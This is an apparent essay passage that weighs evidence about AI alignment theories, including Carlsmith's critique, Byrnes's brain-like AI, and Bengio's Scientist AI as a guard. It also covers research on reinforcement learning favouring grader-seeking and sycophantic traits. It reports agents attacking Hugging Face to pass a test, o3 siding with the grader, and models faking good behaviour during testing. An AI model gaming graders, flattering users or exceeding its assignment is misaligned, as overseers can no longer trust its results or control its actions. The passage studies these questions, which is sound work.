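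People also tend to remember striking failures. Hofstadter's forecast about chess is famous partly because it was so wrong, whereas a correct forecast soon looks obvious and is no longer discussed. If five out of ten predictions that a feat needs agency are wrong, a reader who hears only about those five will think every prediction failed. A search for feats that turned out not to need agency has the same bias.

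The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a bias in the opposite direction among people who worry about AI. He thinks they often "try to have the evidence both ways", treating Sydney's outbursts as a sign that alignment is hard without treating the rarity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easy. Bayes' rule supports his criticism, because if seeing an outburst would raise someone's belief that alignment is hard, seeing none must lower that belief, though perhaps only slightly.

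Vague terms also make the predictions hard to judge. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky suspected that networks produced by training without much general intelligence would do worse at science than even a "village idiot", and Ngo called this a strong prediction. The models of 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The prediction was badly wrong if these models have little general intelligence and doesn't apply if they have a good deal, but neither man had said how to tell. "Agency" has the same problem, because a person who sees a model do something impressive can decide afterwards that it was agentic all along, or that it still isn't.

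Not every demand for a harder test is an evasion, though. Ngo asked what it would mean if a successor to GPT-3 could debate with an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points it had read or making good ones that no professor had ever made. If it was repeating them, he thought, it could win the debate and still be unable to do science. He said this before any such system existed. Ngo found the position reasonable but pointed out that it made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

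### Whether the theory was about stronger systems

Alex Turner and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI alignment, think the failed expectations should lower confidence in the wider theory behind them. In the worked example, they would choose a number well below 0.3. Barnett's main evidence was that by 2023 GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people. He thought earlier writing had implied this would be much harder.

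In 2023 a commenter made a similar point about an example Soares had used in 2017 to explain why goals are hard to specify. In the Disney film Fantasia, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares argued that a machine that maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full always has a reason to do more, since another bucket might raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The commenter replied that a robot run by a language model would probably fill the cauldron and stop, or stop earlier if asked, because it would have learned from human text what people mean by such a request. The commenter granted that this does not change the worries about deception and power-seeking.

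The usual answer to Barnett is that alignment theorists expected a powerful AI to understand human values and doubted only that it would act on them. This answer weakens his example more than it does the cauldron example, because a robot that fills the cauldron and stops is acting on what people want.

Turner disputed the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He argued that nobody had reached this belief by studying how such training affects large networks, and that by 2024 reinforcement learning was among the best tools for making models behave well. One critic replied that the meaning of "reinforcement learning" had changed, because the old warnings were about programs that act in the world and are rewarded for what happens there, while GPT-4's reward came from people comparing pieces of text.

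A commenter on Turner's side dismissed the reply that future algorithms will be different as an "unlimited excuse" for ignoring the evidence at hand. The commenter was right about the algorithm, since the rule DeepSeek used for R1 is closely related to the basic method, which dates from 1992. But the critic was right that the source of the reward matters. Since 2024, developers have moved back towards the kind of reward the old warnings described, by rewarding models for passing tests and completing tasks.

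Another participant warned both sides that training on results can, but need not, produce a system that plans. The participant thought the older writers' mistake was understandable because the most impressive programs of their time, such as DeepMind's Go players, did contain a part that searched for high-scoring moves.

If Turner and Barnett are right, models should keep doing what people ask as training on outcomes increases. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The later copies of o3 sided more with the grader, and some of OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to pass a test. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to say why the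 results differed.

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that GPT-4 was too weak to test the theory. Soares made this case in 2023, when he tied wanting to success at long tasks. Yudkowsky had made a similar case in 2021 by comparing GPT-3 with institutions that produce papers without making scientific progress. He thought GPT-3 could rearrange sentences about economics as a calculator can do arithmetic, and that neither skill is enough to invent a handaxe when nobody has ever seen one. He also expected abilities to jump at thresholds, as when human culture took off, so progress below a threshold would reveal little about what happens above it. Ngo objected that people will do whatever AI can't yet do, which should smooth out any sudden jump.

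In an interview after GPT-4's release, Yudkowsky said that it was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had imagined, and that in 2012 he would not have picked language models as the way forward. He traced his error to a habit of picturing the endpoint, where a machine has every ability, because this was easier than picturing a stage where it has some abilities and lacks others. He thought he could have foreseen such a stage, since abilities were always going to arrive in some order.

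If GPT-4's mixture of abilities was not what he had been picturing, he can hardly claim in the worked example that it had a probability of 0.8 under his earlier view. That view was still compatible with such a system, so a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seems fairer to him than either extreme. This range leaves the final belief between 47% and 64%.

His view can also be tested, because he told Ngo that it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AIs that talk like humans and are ambitious enough to run their own corporations but are still not much good at science. Chatbots held humanlike conversations for about three years before models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. This gap is only weak evidence against him, since he never said how long "a long time" was and the chatbots of 2023 had no such ambition. The evidence would be stronger if models kept making discoveries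 for years without pursuing anything beyond their assignments.

### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks today's systems provide little evidence about the danger in either direction. In *Foom & Doom 2* he accepts that the good behaviour of language models is real evidence about language models, but he expects the danger to come from what he calls brain-like AI, which would learn by reward from the start and use a model of the world to plan, as MuZero does.

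His argument rests on where an ability comes from. He offers a somewhat made-up example, the probability that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem at each stage of its training:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After human feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

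Learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. A model that gets nearly all of its skill by copying people also copies their social behavior, and people who behave nicely in writing are rarely hiding a plan to betray the reader. Brain-like AI would not pick up human behavior this way. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not come to want to queue or feel sympathy for the man.

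However, counting factors of ten understates the last stages, which raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to three in ten, enough to turn a curiosity into a product. Byrnes does worry about these stages. He divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would end if betrayal became possible, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Human feedback removes the last kind, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same to a rater. Rewarding results favours whatever works, and he expects this to increase the share of niceness that would end in betrayal. He presents the proportions as an oversimplified diagram, not as measurements.

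Byrnes (2026) explains in *My AGI safety research* that he has worked on the same threat since 2019 and still thinks human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful. A reader who agrees with him would give both events in the worked example a likelihood ratio close to one and stay near the starting belief. That reader also couldn't count the success of agents built on language models as support for the theory.

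His view can still be tested. He says that people can invent science and technology from scratch and carry out large projects, and he credits this to tricks in the brain's algorithms. The more of this language models do, the weaker his reason to expect a different algorithm. The proofs of 2026 are a step toward such work, though people chose the problems and, in the two most famous cases, helped direct the work.

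### Useful systems without long-term goals

In his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith argues that a useful AI does not have to be a system that pushes its drives to the limit over the long term. He grants that training may leave a model with strange, tangled drives, and that a system which did push them that far would produce a world worthless to humans. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the critique, and he wrote it in his own name only.

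Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. Such a refusal applies to the action itself and doesn't depend on a calculation about the distant future. An honest accountant, for instance, declines to forge a signature without first working out whether the forgery would make the world better. Carlsmith thinks this kind of motivation can work even if it is flawed. He compares it to image-recognition programs, which are reliable enough for many uses even though they can be fooled by specially altered images that would never mislead a person. Similarly, the refusals only have to hold in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets.

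He concedes that an AI with even a few long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. It might also fake good behaviour during testing, and strange drives make it harder to predict what it will do in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than humans, and would rely on them only in early generations, whose work could help make later ones safe.

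Carlsmith's position is compatible with the finding that long projects require persistent pursuit, because a system can pursue an assigned task for a month and then drop it. His position would be hard to defend if models began to go rogue in pursuit of lasting goals unrelated to their instructions. When he wrote, the known cases of bad behaviour mostly involved a recognizable aim such as being helpful or completing the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this description, since they seem to have been trying to get a passing score. But they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, so the refusal that Carlsmith relies on failed in a real case.

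### Whether developers could still choose tools

In April 2023, one commenter in the forum debate about tools and agents made an unusually clear prediction, saying they would be very wrong and very surprised if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years. By this the commenter meant systems that could not carry out long series of actions without people in the loop and could not learn as they went along. The prediction applied only if nobody had coordinated to prevent these abilities.

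With about 16 months left, the commenter looks likely to be right. Agents already complete projects that would take a person a week. The part about learning is less clear, because most deployed models keep notes but don't change their networks as they work. This hardly matters to the outcome, since the commenter would be wrong only if all the conditions were met at once. The comment also predicted that AI was heading for almost exactly the kind of agent that had worried Yudkowsky's institute, which can't be judged until someone can establish what goals the agents have.

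Developers could in principle have stopped at tools, though the commenter thought this would take coordination.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep the other route open. In 2025 he and a group of colleagues proposed what they call a Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues nothing in it. One part proposes theories that could account for the data, and another uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is:

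probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Bengio's group also wants the system to treat each sentence in its data as something a person wrote, which may be false, so that it learns to explain human goals without imitating them. Ordinary language models do imitate human goals, and on the borrowed-agency view, much of their agency comes from this imitation.

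One proposed use is as a guard for other AIs. Suppose an agent wants to run a command, and the guard has two theories about what the command does. The first is 90% likely and implies a 1% risk of harm, and the second is 10% likely and implies a 50% risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6%. A guard that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 1% and might allow the command.

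Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. The leading developers spend far more, and LawZero is not known to have produced a system that rivals the best models. The success of base models is somewhat encouraging, but the best results on harder mathematics and long projects have come from training with rewards. Yudkowsky also objects that a good enough answer to a request for a plan is dangerous no matter what produced it.

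Companies have a strong economic incentive to use agents because, as Gwern argued in 2016, waiting for a person slows software down. A guard fits this incentive better than a tool that only gives advice, because a company can keep its agents and sell them as safer. But the guard would have to be very accurate. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a project and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts the work ten times, and an impatient customer may switch the guard off.

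### What varied training on outcomes may favour

If developers do keep building agents, much depends on which habits their training strengthens. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this and find that it is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that anyone can recognize in a model's answers, such as flattery, it reduces to:

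change in the average trait = covariance of (factor by which training changes an answer's probability, amount of the trait in that answer)

Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader. If one training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen without any reward for mentioning the grader, as long as the answers that mention it tend to succeed more often.

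Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a weak model does better by agreeing with a user who is right 50% of the time. The formula closely matched how quickly the habit grew, but because it follows from the definitions, the match mostly confirms that the researchers measured its terms well. The formula describes how a trait spreads and doesn't by itself predict which trait will become dominant.

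In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as working out what the grader rewards and then doing it.

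Suppose a developer can run 1,000 practice attempts. If the attempts cover ten kinds of task, the model gets 100 attempts to learn the particular tricks of each. Spread over 1,000 kinds of task, they allow one attempt at each, too few to learn any trick that works only there. But in either case, all 1,000 attempts give the model some practice in the habit of asking what the grader wants.

An earlier mathematical sketch from the same line of research, *Physics of RL*, works this out for a model that can succeed at each task either through a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about reward. Which approach comes to dominate depends on how well each works at first, how quickly it improves with practice, and how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Reasoning about reward can become dominant even if the model rarely does it at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough.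 In the sketch, every tenfold cut in the starting frequency requires multiplying the number of tasks by roughly the same factor.

This result depends on strong assumptions, which *Physics of RL* describes as possibly unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore strengthen honest general skills, such as checking one's work, at least as much as it strengthens attention to the grader. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on ten kinds of task and another on a thousand, using the same computing power for each, and then give both the test that Højmark and colleagues used on o3.

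Good habits may spread in the same way. In 2026 OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into an otherwise realistic course of reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for deception and for cheating on tasks. This happened even when the extra training covered only one subject, and the improved models were harder to steer towards harm. The result is real evidence against the prediction about reward-seeking, but a model that had learned to work out what graders like would also score well on most of these evaluations.
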